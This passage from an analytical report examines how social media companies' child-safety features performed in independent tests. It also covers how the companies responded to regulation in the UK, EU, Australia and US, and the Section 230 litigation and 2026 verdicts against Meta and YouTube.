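A year later, a group that included Arturo Béjar, the former Facebook safety engineer, tested whether the tools worked. Researchers at Cybersecurity for Democracy, a project of New York University and Northeastern University, set up accounts posing as teenagers, parents and hostile adults. They then acted out situations in which each feature should have come into play. Fairplay's *Teen Accounts, Broken Promises* (2025) gives the results for 47 of the 53 safety features on a list that Meta had published:

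| Rating | Features | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Ineffective or no longer available | 30 | 64% |
| Reduced harm, with notable limits | 9 | 19% |
| Worked as advertised | 8 | 17% |

All eight features meant to limit sensitive content failed. Instagram blocked some searches about eating disorders but suggested alternatives that led to similar material, and a misspelling got past the block. Five of the seven features for managing time also failed. Testers never saw the promised late-night reminders to close the app, and a heavily promoted prompt to take a break had disappeared. A teenager had to go through 50 switches on ten screens to reduce notifications. The overnight quiet mode worked, as did the rule that parents must approve changes to settings, Daily Sabah reported.

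Meta said the report misrepresented its efforts, according to TribLive. The findings call for some caution, partly because Fairplay and the bereaved parents' groups that helped publish the report campaign for legislation, although Cybersecurity for Democracy does not endorse any. The 64% is the share of items on a list of announcements, many of them older than Teen Accounts, and it gives a minor feature that Meta had dropped the same weight as private accounts for everyone. A few test accounts cannot rule out that some teenagers receive reminders. Meta could answer these points by publishing how often each tool activates and what happens next, but the report found no sign that it had.

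A larger test of all four platforms produced a similar result. Between December 2025 and June 2026, researchers at the same two universities checked whether each safety feature worked as described and whether a child could realistically use it. They found 51 of 86 features broken, buried in settings or missing, according to the Social Science Research Council. The Star's *Many child safety features on social apps don't work, report finds* (2026) reported that Snapchat, for example, let adults send message requests to children they did not know. i24NEWS's *Can you actually keep your kids safe online?* (2026) noted that the Heat Initiative, a campaign group, supported this work as well.

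Both tests measured whether features work, but a feature can work without reducing harm. *Analyzing Social Media Claims regarding Youth Online Safety Features* (2025) examined the companies' public statements and found that the companies rarely offer evidence of reduced harm. Many of the newer tools also depend on parents. LSE's *New report signals more work needed in child online safety* (2026) says the owners of the four platforms have moved from default protections towards parental controls.

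### Cuts and reversals

A company can withdraw a voluntary change whenever it likes. In September 2022, Meta disbanded its Responsible Innovation team, which looked for potential harms in new products. Its layoffs over the following months included at least 16 people from Instagram's well-being group and more than 100 jobs in trust, integrity and responsibility. These losses show that safety staff had no special protection when money was tight, but they don't prove that Meta singled out safety, because it was cutting staff across the company at the time.

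On January 7, 2025, Meta announced that it would stop using outside fact-checkers in the United States and relax its rules on subjects such as immigration and gender identity. It would also show people more political content, which undid much of its most expensive voluntary change. Meta argued that it had been removing too much legitimate speech, and Zuckerberg conceded that it would now catch less of the harmful material. Tech Policy Press counted roughly 80 pages of rules still in force, on matters such as bullying, fraud and terrorism.

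Donald Trump, whose party had long accused Facebook of suppressing conservative posts, returned to the presidency two weeks later. Outside pressure can therefore push a company away from safety measures as well as towards them. Meta kept Teen Accounts, and the states suing it over harm to children continued their lawsuits. This contrast fits the idea that voluntary measures last about as long as the pressure behind them, but it also fits the simpler explanation that Zuckerberg had always cared more about protecting children than about policing political speech.

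### Losing use now to keep it later

Some changes lower use at first and raise it later, which makes it hard to tell whether a company gave anything up by making them. In an experiment, Facebook sent some users only the notifications it judged relevant. They spent less time on the service at first, but after a year they were spending more time on it than users who received the usual notifications. YouTube saw a similar pattern when it demoted tabloid-style videos in 2015. Watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but within three months it had recovered and overtaken that of a comparison group.

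Facebook also tested the reverse by switching off many of its penalties for low-quality posts, such as clickbait, for a random group of users. After a month these users were seeing about 0.4% more posts, but after two years they were less active than everyone else. Whether such penalties appear to reduce or increase use therefore depends on how long the test runs.

These examples come from *Evaluating for the Long Term* (2026), for which Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues gathered 26 specialists from 15 platforms and four universities. The specialists agreed that such reversals are rare. In 95% of 200 Netflix experiments, two weeks of data would have led to the same decision as two months of data. But the specialists named changes to content quality as one of the exceptions, and many safety changes fall into that category.

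Time horizons therefore matter a great deal. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a change lowers revenue by 0.5% for three months and raises it by 0.2% in every month after that. Adding up the monthly percentages gives:

after six months: (3 × −0.5) + (3 × 0.2) = −0.9

after twelve months: (3 × −0.5) + (9 × 0.2) = +0.3

A team with a twelve-month target would make this change, but a team with a six-month target would reject it. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) reports that teams commonly have targets of six to twelve months and decide whether to launch a feature after a one- or two-week test. Companies may therefore reject safety changes that would eventually have made up for their early losses.

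These cases are best classified by what the company expected when it acted. If it expected to earn the loss back, it showed patience, which is a good quality but not the same as self-restraint. Patience gives a company reason to protect users only from things that eventually drive them away. People tire of clickbait and leave, but compulsive use keeps them coming back, so even a company planning decades ahead could find no commercial reason to reduce it.

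### Sorting the cases

| Change | Did it cost use or revenue? | Before any legal requirement? | Under threat? | What became of it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook favours friends over video, 2017–18 | Time fell about 5% after the video cuts; no visible loss of revenue | Yes | Yes, election scandal | Kept, with later fixes |
| YouTube demotes borderline videos, 2019 | Very little | Yes | Yes, critical reporting | Kept; recommendations partly rebounded |
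| Instagram hides like counts, 2019–21 | About 1% of revenue in tests; almost nothing as an option | Yes | Yes, concern about teenagers | Launched only as an option |
| Instagram pauses its children's version, 2021 | Possible growth only | Yes | Yes, leak and attorneys general | Paused |
| Facebook stops using comments and shares to rank politics, 2021–22 | Use fell | Yes | Yes, Capitol attack | Largely reversed in 2025 |
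| TikTok's 60-minute prompt, 2023 | About 1.4% of teenagers' time | Yes | Yes, state investigations | Kept |
| Instagram Teen Accounts, 2024 | Unknown | Yes, in the US | Yes, lawsuits and a bill | Kept; many tools failed tests |

Safety changes tended to last when they did little harm to the company's business. Instagram made one that threatened more harm optional before launch, and Facebook largely reversed another after a few years. The exception is Facebook's 2018 feed change, which reduced viewing time but protected the number of people who came back each day.

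How many of the seven changes count as self-restraint depends on how they are coded. If any measured loss of use or revenue is enough, three qualify: Facebook's two changes and TikTok's prompt. Excluding the prompt as trivial leaves two. If the company must also have expected a lasting loss of revenue, only the change to political posts might qualify, and even that is doubtful. Generous coding that counted lost growth and probable but unmeasured losses could reach six, leaving out only the option to hide likes. The rate of restraint could therefore range from zero to 86%, which is wider than statistical uncertainty alone would produce in a sample this small.

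These seven are also changes that companies made, so the list leaves out most of those they refused. Adding two that Zuckerberg turned down, the proposed ban on beauty filters and the wider fix for reshared posts, would lower the middle count from three in seven to three in nine. The list also leaves out restraint that rarely made the news. Cunningham and colleagues report that most platforms give substantial weight to quality when they rank posts, even though this lowers engagement in the short run.

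Facebook twice accepted a measurable drop in use to make changes that no law required, so it is too strong to say that platform companies never restrained themselves at a real loss until compelled. But every change in the table was made while the company was under threat. The largest platforms have been in trouble with the press, legislators or prosecutors almost continuously since 2016, so there are hardly any examples since then of how they behave when nobody is threatening them.

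## How companies responded when laws were proposed

Social media companies made many of their voluntary safety changes while legislators were considering new laws. Laws are easier to study than scandals because each has a text, a deadline and a jurisdiction. Before a proposed rule is enforced, a company can comply early, lobby for a different rule, challenge the rule in court, or withdraw a product (or threaten to). Companies often do several of these at once. In October 2021, TikTok's head of public policy for the Americas told the US Senate that the company "strongly and enthusiastically" supported laws like Britain's new code on children's data. The next year, a trade association whose members included TikTok sued to stop California's version.

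Early compliance can look like self-restraint but, like any change made under threat, it says little about what the company would have done otherwise.

### 128 changes and their dates

*Impact of regulation on children's digital lives* (Wood, 2024), a study for a research centre at the London School of Economics, provides the best available count of changes that companies announced to children's safety and privacy. Wood searched the websites of Meta, Google, TikTok and Snap and found 128 such changes between 2017 and early 2024. Of these, 63 were default protections, which apply unless someone switches them off, 37 were tools that a child or parent has to switch on, and the rest offered information or support.

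| Year | Changes announced | Legal events |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 3 | |
| 2018 | 7 | |
| 2019 | 12 | |
| 2020 | 10 | UK code finalised |
| 2021 | 42 | UK code takes full effect in September |
| 2022 | 16 | EU passes the Digital Services Act |
| 2023 | 30 | UK passes the Online Safety Act; the EU act starts to bind the largest platforms |
| 2024 (first quarter) | 8 | EU act takes full effect |

Under the UK's Age Appropriate Design Code, written by the country's data protection regulator, services that children are likely to use should have high privacy settings by default. The companies announced an average of eight changes a year before 2021, 42 in 2021, and an average of 23 a year in the two years after. Only 12 of the 63 default protections came before 2021.

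The timing does not prove that the code caused the changes. The announcements mention a law only five times, and never mention the code. Other events in 2021, including the Haugen leak, could also have prompted changes. Instagram announced four of the year's 42 changes together in December, three months after the code's deadline and the day before Adam Mosseri testified to the Senate. It was probably responding to US lawmakers at least as much as to the British code.

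The count also gives major and minor changes equal weight. Private accounts for younger teenagers count as one change, and so do "kindness stickers" on Messenger Kids. The 42 changes also represent far fewer than 42 decisions, since seven of TikTok's changes in 2021 come from a single blog post, and two of those seem to repeat rules on virtual gifts and direct messages that Wood had already logged for 2019 and 2020.

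Wood had to rely on what the companies chose to publish. Only eight of the 50 companies Wood wrote to replied, and companies had made some major changes without announcing them. Wood is a former deputy head of the regulator that issued the code, and the research centre receives money from the 5Rights Foundation, which campaigns for such rules. A second count, *UK Age Appropriate Design Code Assessment* (2024), found 91 changes on six platforms, but it relied on the same kind of company announcements and assumed that the code had "catalyzed" the changes.

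Differences between countries are better evidence than dates that regulation caused a change. Poki, a free games site with more than 60 million users, restricted its tracking of players and raised its default privacy settings, but only in the UK. Snap restricted personalised advertising aimed at teenagers in the EU and the UK. A company worried about its reputation, or about children in general, would have had little reason to limit the changes to those places. Executives also gave the code some credit. In September 2020, a year before the deadline, TikTok's Theo Bertram told a parliamentary committee that the code was "already changing our business operations".

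These examples show that the law caused some of the 128 changes, but not how many. They also make self-restraint in the United States harder to count. TikTok told the Senate that it had "voluntarily implemented much of" the British code for American users. Someone who looked only at US law would count those changes as voluntary, even though Britain had already required TikTok to build them.

### Britain after the deadline

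The Online Safety Act of 2023 goes further than the code, requiring platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services pose to children. The communications regulator, Ofcom, enforces it, and its detailed rules for protecting children took effect in July 2025. Wood's follow-up study, summarised in 5Rights Foundation's *Impact of regulation of children’s digital lives*, recorded 108 changes on 70 platforms between 2024 and 2026. It also found that the four largest companies had moved towards parental controls.

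Few families use such tools. Snap told the Senate in 2024 that about 400,000 of its 60 million users under 18 had parental controls, or 0.67%. Posos Devrani (2026), in *Regulation is working. That might be the problem*, puts part of the blame on the act itself, which treats a company that follows Ofcom's codes as having met its underlying duty and so gives it no legal reason to do more than the codes list. Posos Devrani also allows for a more innocent explanation, that these companies may already have changed their most important defaults and had fewer left to change. A list of the remaining risky defaults would help settle the matter, but neither of Wood's counts provides one.

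The companies were slow to adopt even some of the measures the codes listed. In March 2026 the two British regulators accused Meta, Snap, TikTok and others of "failing to put children’s safety at the heart of their products", according to The Independent's *Watchdogs call on big tech to ‘urgently’ do more to protect children* (2026). In May, Ofcom said that no company with a minimum age of 13 had convinced it that the limit was working. It found that 84% of children aged 8 to 12 used at least one of the five largest services, as CARE's *Ofcom increases scrutiny on YouTube and TikTok over child safety* (2026) reported. That figure overstates how many children broke the age rules, because the five services include YouTube, which a child can watch without an account.

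Snap agreed under pressure from Ofcom to block adult strangers from contacting children by default, according to Digital Watch's *Ofcom says major platforms will introduce new child safety measures*. Ofcom's codes on illegal content, in force since March 2025, had already recommended this. Snap also promised effective age checks, 5Rights Foundation's *Ofcom intervention pushes Snap, Meta and Roblox to commit to child safety* reported.

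### The European Union and addictive design

The EU's Digital Services Act contains some precise rules. One bans advertising to children based on profiles of their behaviour, and all four companies announced changes to comply before it took effect. Another requires the largest platforms to offer a feed that does not rely on profiling. The companies complied by adding this feed as an option, because the act does not say which feed should be the default. Few Instagram users hid like counts when they had to turn the setting on themselves, so few people are likely to switch feeds.

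The EU's Digital Services Act is vaguer about addictive design. It requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce "systemic risks", and the European Commission must show that a particular feature breaks that duty. The Commission can do so quickly when the company has little at stake. In April 2024 it opened a case on TikTok Lite, an app that rewarded people with vouchers and other benefits for watching videos, and said it might order the company to suspend the service in the EU. TikTok suspended the rewards within days, and that August it made a binding promise not to bring them back.

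The Commission opened its investigation into the main TikTok app in February 2024 and took two years to reach a preliminary finding that infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and the personalised feed together broke the law. TikTok rejected the finding, which it can contest before the Commission decides whether to impose a fine. TikTok could give up a recently launched rewards scheme with little effect on its business, but the features in this larger case are the core of its product. LSE reported that, as of May 2026, regulators in Britain and the EU were enforcing their rules more actively, but there was no evidence yet of a broader change in the companies' strategy.

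### Australia's minimum age

Australia chose a simpler rule, which since December 2025 has required the largest platforms to take reasonable steps to stop children under 16 from holding accounts. Before it took effect, the companies lobbied over which platforms it should cover. The government at first planned to exempt YouTube, which Meta and TikTok complained was unfair. It dropped the exemption in July 2025.

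The companies then removed many accounts. Meta removed 1,536,000 Facebook and Instagram accounts in its first year under the law, according to The Straits Times' *Meta says Australia social media ban hit 1.5 million teen accounts* (2026). The effect on children was smaller. Xinhua's *Social media use among Australian under-16s falling since ban implemented* (2026) reported the first results from a long-term study by the online safety regulator, eSafety. The share of children with an account fell from 52.4% to 42.1% in about three months, and the share using any of the platforms, with or without an account, fell from 85.9% to 81.5%. The study's second survey covered 803 children aged 10 to 15, according to EconoTimes' *eSafety Survey Finds Lower Share of Children With Restricted Accounts*.

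The law bans accounts, not viewing, so the 42.1% figure for accounts is a better measure of the platforms' failure than the headline figure of eight in ten children still on social media. It is still high. Australia has about two million children aged 10 to 15, so roughly a million of them had an account on at least one of the platforms before the ban. Meta alone has since removed about one and a half times that many accounts. Some children must have had several accounts or opened new ones, and some accounts may have been dormant, so the number of accounts removed is a poor guide to how many children have left.

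Xinhua's *Australia's social media ban for under-16s shows limited early impact* (2026) described a smaller study of 408 adolescents that helps to explain why so many stayed. About two thirds had been asked to verify their age, most often by stating it or submitting a photo, and between 15% and 19% had used a fake account. Daily use held steady among 12- and 13-year-olds and fell slightly among those aged 14 and 15. According to Holt (2026), in *Australia's social media ban for under-16s has had limited impact so far*, eSafety found no significant change in children's use of AI chatbots, despite a fear that they would turn to chatbots because of the ban.

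These results on use all come from the first few months, and the dispute has since grown. The regulator blamed the platforms' weak age checks. *Australia moves to double Big Tech fines and arm its regulator* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a bill that would raise the maximum fine from A$49.5 million to A$99 million and let the regulator demand board minutes and internal emails. In October 2026 the government was preparing to sue Meta, TikTok, Snapchat and YouTube, according to *Australia prepares to sue social platforms over age violations* (Hutchinson, 2026). Reddit has challenged the law as a limit on political communication, and Australia's highest court heard the arguments in November.

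### Lobbying for a different rule

The US Congress has passed no comparable law. The Kids Online Safety Act, which two senators introduced in 2022, would require platforms to take reasonable care that their design features do not contribute to certain harms to minors, such as eating disorders and compulsive use. The Senate passed a version by 91 votes to 3 in July 2024. The House did not vote on it before the session ended, so its sponsors had to reintroduce it in 2025.

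Snap, Microsoft and X supported the bill, while NetChoice, a trade association whose members include Meta, Google, TikTok and Snap itself, opposed it. Meta campaigned for a different law, under which app stores would check users' ages and ask parents for consent before a child downloads an app. Utah passed the first such law in March 2025. Meta has a reasonable case, since parents would deal with one system instead of dozens. But the work would fall mainly on Apple and Google, which run the stores, and the law would leave Instagram's feed as it is.

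Companies can also use a rule they once criticised to argue against a new one. Wood found that the platforms had criticised the Age Appropriate Design Code in 2019, before it took effect. Two years later they praised it to Parliament and complained that the Online Safety Bill did not follow it closely enough.

One clause of the same bill could have forced messaging services to scan encrypted messages for images of child abuse. In 2023 WhatsApp, which Meta owns, said it would rather let Britain block it than weaken its encryption. Ministers kept the clause but said the regulator would use it only once scanning was technically feasible. WhatsApp had a principled reason to object, and many security experts agreed with it, so the episode is poor evidence of indifference to safety. It does show that a large platform can bargain with a government by threatening to leave, as Meta later did in New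 Mexico. Smaller services have less leverage. When Mississippi began to enforce an age-check law in August 2025, the social network Bluesky blocked users there, saying it could not afford to comply.

### Suing the states

As Congress stalled, states passed their own laws, and NetChoice has challenged them in dozens of lawsuits. The best-known lawsuit is over California's Age-Appropriate Design Code Act of 2022, which was modelled on the British code. The act required companies to assess whether their products could expose children to harmful material, and to reduce that risk. NetChoice argued that this made companies censor lawful speech on the state's behalf, which the First Amendment forbids. In August 2024 a federal appeals court agreed with NetChoice about that requirement and sent most of the rest of the case back to the trial judge. The judge blocked the whole law again in March 2025,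 and California appealed.

The trade group NetChoice has won rulings against laws in Arkansas and Ohio, but courts have been more willing to allow rules about design. In September 2025 a federal appeals court let California enforce most of a law on addictive feeds, though it blocked a part that would have hidden like counts from children by default. In 2024 the Supreme Court had treated a platform's choice of posts under its own content standards as protected expression, but left open the central question of whether a feed that only follows users' behaviour has the same protection.

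These lawsuits do not by themselves prove bad faith, even though the companies praised the code in London and fought it in California. A company may believe that a change is good for children and also that a state has no power to order it, and judges have often agreed that the state lacks that power. A fairer test is whether the companies voluntarily adopt what they say no government may impose. TikTok said it had done so with much of the British code, while Instagram dropped its own plan to hide like counts by default.

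### The case against these laws

Civil liberties groups have objected to proposed laws too. The American Civil Liberties Union, among others, opposed the Kids Online Safety Act because officials hostile to gay or transgender people could enforce it by treating information for them as harmful. A platform that risks a lawsuit for leaving some posts up, but nothing for removing them, will tend to remove too many. The bill's sponsors responded by narrowing it to design features and limiting the role of state attorneys general. But a recommender system does harm partly through what it recommends, so regulating its design can end up regulating content.

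Age checks raise a separate problem, because a platform can identify children only by checking adults as well. People may have to give up their anonymity and trust a company with their documents. In October 2025 the chat service Discord said that hackers had broken into a contractor's systems and might have seen identity documents from about 70,000 users, many of whom had submitted them to prove their age. Wood adds that children without papers, such as refugees, could lose access altogether. LSE's *Social media bans risk excluding children from important opportunities* (2026) reported a survey of 29,169 European children aged 9 to 16, in which 45% agreed that an age ban would limit their freedom and rights.

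These are strong objections to checking everyone's age, but weaker ones to regulation in general. The British code lets a company skip the age check if it gives every user the protections meant for children. Doing so would protect privacy better than any age check, but it would also limit the profiling of adults, who bring in most of the advertising revenue.

### What makes companies act early

Supporters of regulation say this record shows that laws work even before they become binding, while critics say it shows companies shaping the rules to suit themselves. Each side is right about some of the rules. The companies acted early on the EU's ban on profiled advertising to children, which was precise, had a set date and left most of their business unaffected. They moved much more slowly on age checks, which were the subject of only four of the 128 announcements in Wood's first study. Advertising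 revenue may explain the delay, since Wood cites an estimate that six platforms earned nearly $11 billion in 2022 from advertising to Americans under 18. Age checks spread once the law required them more explicitly. By 2026, 46 of the 70 platforms in the follow-up study used at least one method, though LSE notes that 11 platforms still relied entirely on users to state their age.

A distant deadline also had less effect than a near one. The British regulator published the final code in January 2020, and the four companies announced only ten changes that year. By Wood's count, 21 changes came in the summer and early autumn of 2021, as the deadline arrived. Companies can therefore act before a fine or a court order, so the third premise is too strong if "compelled" means punished. It is more plausible if a law with a deadline counts as compulsion. When a bill may never pass, a company has much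 less reason to change its product and may well choose to spend money on trying to change the bill.

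## Lawsuits, verdicts and the limits of legal immunity

Congress has passed no law on addictive design, so most of the pressure on platform companies in the United States comes from lawsuits. By August 2026 the companies faced more than 3,000 in federal court alone, according to Insurance Journal's *Appeals Court* (2026). Lawyers got past Section 230 by suing the companies as manufacturers of defective products. This approach produced its first large awards in 2026, but judges still disagree about which parts of an app count as design, and Meta is contesting the main verdicts.

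### The speed filter

In May 2017, three young men died in Wisconsin when their car ran off the road at about 113 miles per hour and hit a tree. Minutes earlier, a passenger had used Snapchat's Speed Filter, which displayed the user's speed over a photo or video. Snapchat also awarded trophies without explaining how to earn them, and many users suspected that a picture taken at 100 miles per hour would earn one. The parents of two of the dead sued Snap. They argued that the filter and the rewards together tempted young people to speed, and that Snap should have known this from news reports, a petition and at least three earlier accidents.

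A trial judge dismissed the case under Section 230. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, revived it in an opinion by Judge Kim Wardlaw. As Wardlaw (2021), in *Lemmon v. Snap*, explained, Section 230 protects a company only if three things are true: it runs an online service, the lawsuit treats it as a publisher or speaker, and the information at issue came from somebody else. Snap ran an online service, but the parents were suing it as a product designer. A manufacturer has a duty to make its products reasonably safe, and Snap could have met that duty without altering anything its users posted. The claim also did not rest on anyone else's information, because Snap had built the filter and the rewards itself. (Suits over chatbots may start from a different position for the same reason, since no other user writes a chatbot's replies.)

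Under Wardlaw's ruling, the parents still could not sue Snap for showing their sons other people's speeding videos, because that would treat the company as a publisher. The court did not decide whether the filter had caused the crash, but it allowed the parents to try to prove that it had.

The law professor Eric Goldman objected in *The Ninth Circuit's Confusing Ruling Over Snapchat's Speed Filter* (2021) that the filter's only purpose was to help people create content. That is true, but a driver can crash while taking a picture that nobody else ever sees. The filter was an unusually easy case because Snap had made the dangerous part itself. An endless feed is a harder case because most of what keeps people scrolling is other people's posts.

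### Which features count as design

In November 2023, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, who oversees the federal cases, rejected both the companies' argument that Section 230 barred every product claim before her and the plaintiffs' argument that it barred none. In the Northern District of California's *Order granting and denying in part* (2023), she went through the features one at a time and asked whether a company could fix each alleged defect without changing what it published. She used the same method on the states' claims against Meta in *In re Social Media Adolescent Addiction* (2024).

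| Feature | Does Section 230 protect it? | Her reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Weak age checks | No | A company could alert parents without changing any post |
| Lack of tools for limiting one's own time | No | Users could choose to see less, and the company could still publish as much |
| Filters that alter a user's face | No | A child can be harmed by the altered picture without posting it |
| Alerts about the company's own content, such as Snap's awards | No | The company created the content |
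| Alerts about other users' posts, likes and comments | Yes | They are part of publishing what users provide |
| Infinite scroll and autoplay | Yes | A fix would mean publishing less |
| Like counts | Yes | They only add up users' own reactions |
| Recommending children's accounts to adult strangers | Yes | A profile is user content |
| Algorithms that rank posts to increase use | Yes | Deciding what to show, when and to whom is an editor's job |

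A "no" in this table means only that Section 230 did not end the claim. The plaintiffs still had to prove it.

Her ruling on infinite scroll is the easiest to question. She reasoned that a company could give the feed an end only by publishing fewer posts. But it could instead pause the feed after every 20 posts and show a button for more, which would keep every post available. Such a pause is close to the optional time limits that she treated as outside the immunity.

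In the parallel state cases in Los Angeles, however, Judge Carolyn Kuhl treated endless scroll as a design feature that affects users whatever the posts contain, according to Benesch's *California's Social Media Litigation Poses Potential To Reshape The Legal Landscape* (2026). She struck out claims that depended on particular content, such as videos of "blackout" challenges, in which children choke themselves until they faint. The companies had also asked her to remove allegations about child predators, according to *Courts Ruling re Defendants Motion to Strike* (2024). Two judges in the same state, applying the same federal statute, have therefore disagreed about endless scroll, the feature at the centre of the litigation.

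Under Gonzalez Rogers's federal ruling, Section 230 protects some notifications but not others, even when they disrupt sleep equally. Snap is not protected if it wakes a teenager at 2 a.m. with an award, but Instagram is protected if it wakes the same teenager because a friend has liked a photo. Instagram could hold that alert until morning without altering the friend's like, but Gonzalez Rogers treated the timing of such alerts as a publisher's decision.

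Plaintiffs have had the most trouble with claims about recommendation algorithms. The injured users argued that the algorithms were built to hold children's attention for as long as possible, not to bring them content they wanted. Gonzalez Rogers replied that the motive made no difference, because otherwise any website that earned money by keeping people interested would lose its protection. The states then argued that the algorithms did harm whatever they recommended. She answered that this only confirmed that the algorithms were neutral towards content, which counts in a company's favour under Ninth Circuit precedent. Section 230 also blocks claims that the recommended posts did the harm, because other users wrote them, so in her court a claim that the ranking itself is defective fails either way.

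Claims about a platform's design suit compulsive use better than harm from social comparison, which depends more on what the posts show. If the posts were replaced with equally absorbing ones on other subjects, a teenager who cannot stop scrolling at midnight would lose just as much sleep, but a girl who feels ugly after seeing a hundred enviable strangers might feel much better. This is a problem for the plaintiffs because the strongest evidence of serious harm, from Facebook's arrival at American colleges, points more towards comparison than towards loss of control.

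Gonzalez Rogers declined to dismiss claims that Meta had failed to warn people about known risks of addiction, even from features whose design Section 230 protected. She noted that no court in the related cases had yet held that Section 230 barred such claims in general, and cited rulings from California, Arkansas, New Mexico and Utah. Under this approach, Meta may be liable for not disclosing the risks it knew about infinite scroll, even if it is free to offer the feature. Because these claims depend on what Meta knew, its internal research became central to the lawsuits.

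### Whose speech is a feed?

The companies' second defence is that arranging posts is expression protected by the First Amendment. Meta made both this argument and the Section 230 argument in Los Angeles. The two appear to conflict, because Section 230 covers information from other people, while the First Amendment argument depends on the feed being Meta's own message.

Rohingya refugees from Myanmar tried to use this conflict in *Doe v. Meta Platforms, Inc.*, in which they sought at least $150 billion. They alleged that Facebook's algorithm had promoted hatred of the Rohingya because hateful posts drew more reactions, and that the posts had incited violence against them. They cited the Supreme Court's 2024 ruling on feeds to argue that Section 230 did not cover the algorithm if it was Meta's own speech.

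The Ninth Circuit rejected the refugees' argument and upheld the dismissal of their case. Its precedents already treated recommending posts as publishing other people's content. In one, the court ruled for a website that had recommended a discussion group to a man who bought heroin through it and died. The court distinguished the speed filter case because the danger there did not depend on what anyone else had posted, whereas the refugees' case was about what the posts said.

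Another federal appeals court, the Third Circuit in Philadelphia, took the opposite view in 2024. TikTok's algorithm had shown a blackout challenge video to a ten-year-old girl, who died attempting the challenge. The court let her mother sue TikTok, reasoning that the recommendation was the company's own speech. An American's right to sue over a recommendation may therefore depend on where the case is heard.

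The companies' two defences are less contradictory than they look. A newspaper editor who chooses which readers' letters to print is both expressing a judgement and publishing other people's words. But someone defamed by a letter can sue the newspaper, because Congress gave only online services protection from such suits. Congress, at least as much as judges, should decide whether a company that ranks billions of posts by predicted engagement still deserves that protection.

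### No early exit

In August 2026 Meta and TikTok lost their attempt to appeal immediately against Gonzalez Rogers's refusal to dismiss many of the claims. They had argued that Section 230 gave them a right not to face a trial at all. Losing parties in federal court normally have to wait for a final judgment before they can appeal, but some defendants do have a right to avoid trial and can appeal sooner. Government officials, for example, can appeal immediately if a judge denies them qualified immunity, as the digital rights group EFF explains.

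Meta relied on the wording of Section 230, under which "no cause of action may be brought and no liability may be imposed" contrary to it. It argued that the first half must bar lawsuits, because otherwise it would add nothing to the second. In the Ninth Circuit's *People of the State of California v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2026), Judge Jacqueline Nguyen answered that Congress sometimes repeats itself to be safe. She concluded that Section 230 was a defence to liability, which a company could raise again on appeal after a trial. The court did not decide whether Gonzalez Rogers had drawn the line between design and publishing correctly. EPIC, a privacy group that had supported the plaintiffs, makes the same point in *Ninth Circuit Rules That Tech Companies Can’t Prematurely Appeal Section 230 Losses* (2026).

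Critics of the ruling worry that smaller services may remove lawful posts because they cannot afford years of litigation, even in cases they would win. This is a serious concern, although trial judges can still dismiss weak claims at the start. Meta can easily pay its lawyers, so for a company of its size the greater burden of a long case is having to hand over internal documents and let lawyers question its executives under oath.

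### The first Los Angeles verdict

The 20-year-old plaintiff known as KGM told a Los Angeles jury that she started using YouTube at 6 and Instagram at 9, and that as a child she was on social media "all day long". She said she became addicted and that the addiction made her mental health problems worse. Her lawyers blamed endless feeds, autoplay and notifications, and accused Meta and YouTube of designing their products negligently and failing to warn users of the danger. Because of Section 230, the jurors were told to ignore the content she had watched. TikTok and Snap, which she had also sued, settled before the trial.

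The two sides disagreed most about causation. Meta pointed to her turbulent home life and said that none of her therapists had identified social media as the cause of her problems. But under California law, she needed to show only that the companies' negligence was a substantial factor, meaning more than a trivial contribution. A difficult childhood does not rule that out, and may make a child more vulnerable.

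YouTube compared itself to television. According to its records, the plaintiff had spent an average of about one minute a day on YouTube Shorts, its endless feed of short videos. The figure weakens the claim about Shorts, but it doesn't cover most of her childhood. Shorts launched in 2020, when she was about 14, and her use of YouTube had declined as she got older.

On March 25, 2026, after more than 40 hours of deliberation, the jury found Meta and YouTube liable. *Jury finds Instagram and YouTube liable* (Huamani and Ortutay, 2026) reported that jurors awarded the plaintiff $3 million in compensation and held Meta 70% responsible and YouTube 30%. They recommended another $3 million in punitive damages, $2.1 million from Meta and $900,000 from YouTube, after finding that the companies had acted with malice, oppression or fraud. If the compensation is split the same way, Meta owes $4.2 million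 in total and YouTube $1.8 million. Nine of the 12 jurors had to agree on each claim, and two consistently sided with the companies.

The jury's main finding was that the companies' negligence had, more likely than not, contributed substantially to one woman's harm. This does not establish how many other users have been harmed in the same way, and another jury could reach a different conclusion about another user. The jurors also found that both companies knew their products were dangerous, or likely to be, when minors used them. That finding concerns the companies' conduct and not only KGM, so it bears more directly on what they knew than on how common the harm is. It is particularly notable for YouTube, because there is little public record of its internal research.

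The companies asked Judge Kuhl to overturn the verdict or order a new trial. Meta argued that KGM had been addicted to other people's content, not to the platforms (Varona, *Meta Says Section 230 Foils Social Media Addiction Verdict*, 2026). Kuhl refused in early June (MediaPost, *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict*, 2026). Meta filed a notice of appeal in July, and YouTube said it would appeal too (ABC News, *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame*, 2026).

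Companies that lose large cases routinely appeal, so Meta's appeal is not evidence that the verdict was wrong, but it does raise a real legal question. KGM's lawyers won by blaming features that Gonzalez Rogers had held immune from design-defect claims. Appeals courts generally accept a jury's view of the facts and look for errors of law, so Meta's best chance is probably to persuade them that Kuhl should have treated infinite scroll as immune. If Meta succeeds, KGM could lose her award without any court deciding that Instagram had not harmed her.

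### New Mexico

A day before the Los Angeles verdict, a jury in New Mexico found that Meta had broken the state's consumer protection law. The state had sued in 2023, accusing Meta of misleading the public about how safe its apps were for children and of exposing children to sexual exploitation. A judge let the case proceed in 2024, while acknowledging "considerable issues" about the difference between design and publishing. The jury counted 75,000 violations, and the penalty came to $5,000 for each:

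75,000 × $5,000 = $375 million

The New Mexico penalty is more than 60 times KGM's award, but the two sums measure different things. Her award was mostly compensation for harm to one person and punishment for causing it. A civil penalty under a consumer protection law punishes each violation, and the state does not have to prove that Instagram caused a particular child's illness. The New Mexico verdict is therefore strong evidence that Meta misled people and treated young users unfairly, but weaker evidence about what its apps did to their mental health. Meta said it would appeal.

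In the second stage of the case, a judge alone decided the state's public nuisance claim. In August 2026 the judge ruled for the state and ordered Meta to pay a further $567 million, bringing the total for the two awards to $942 million. The judge also required Meta to change its conduct in New Mexico. The state had sought changes including effective age checks and better protection of children from predators.

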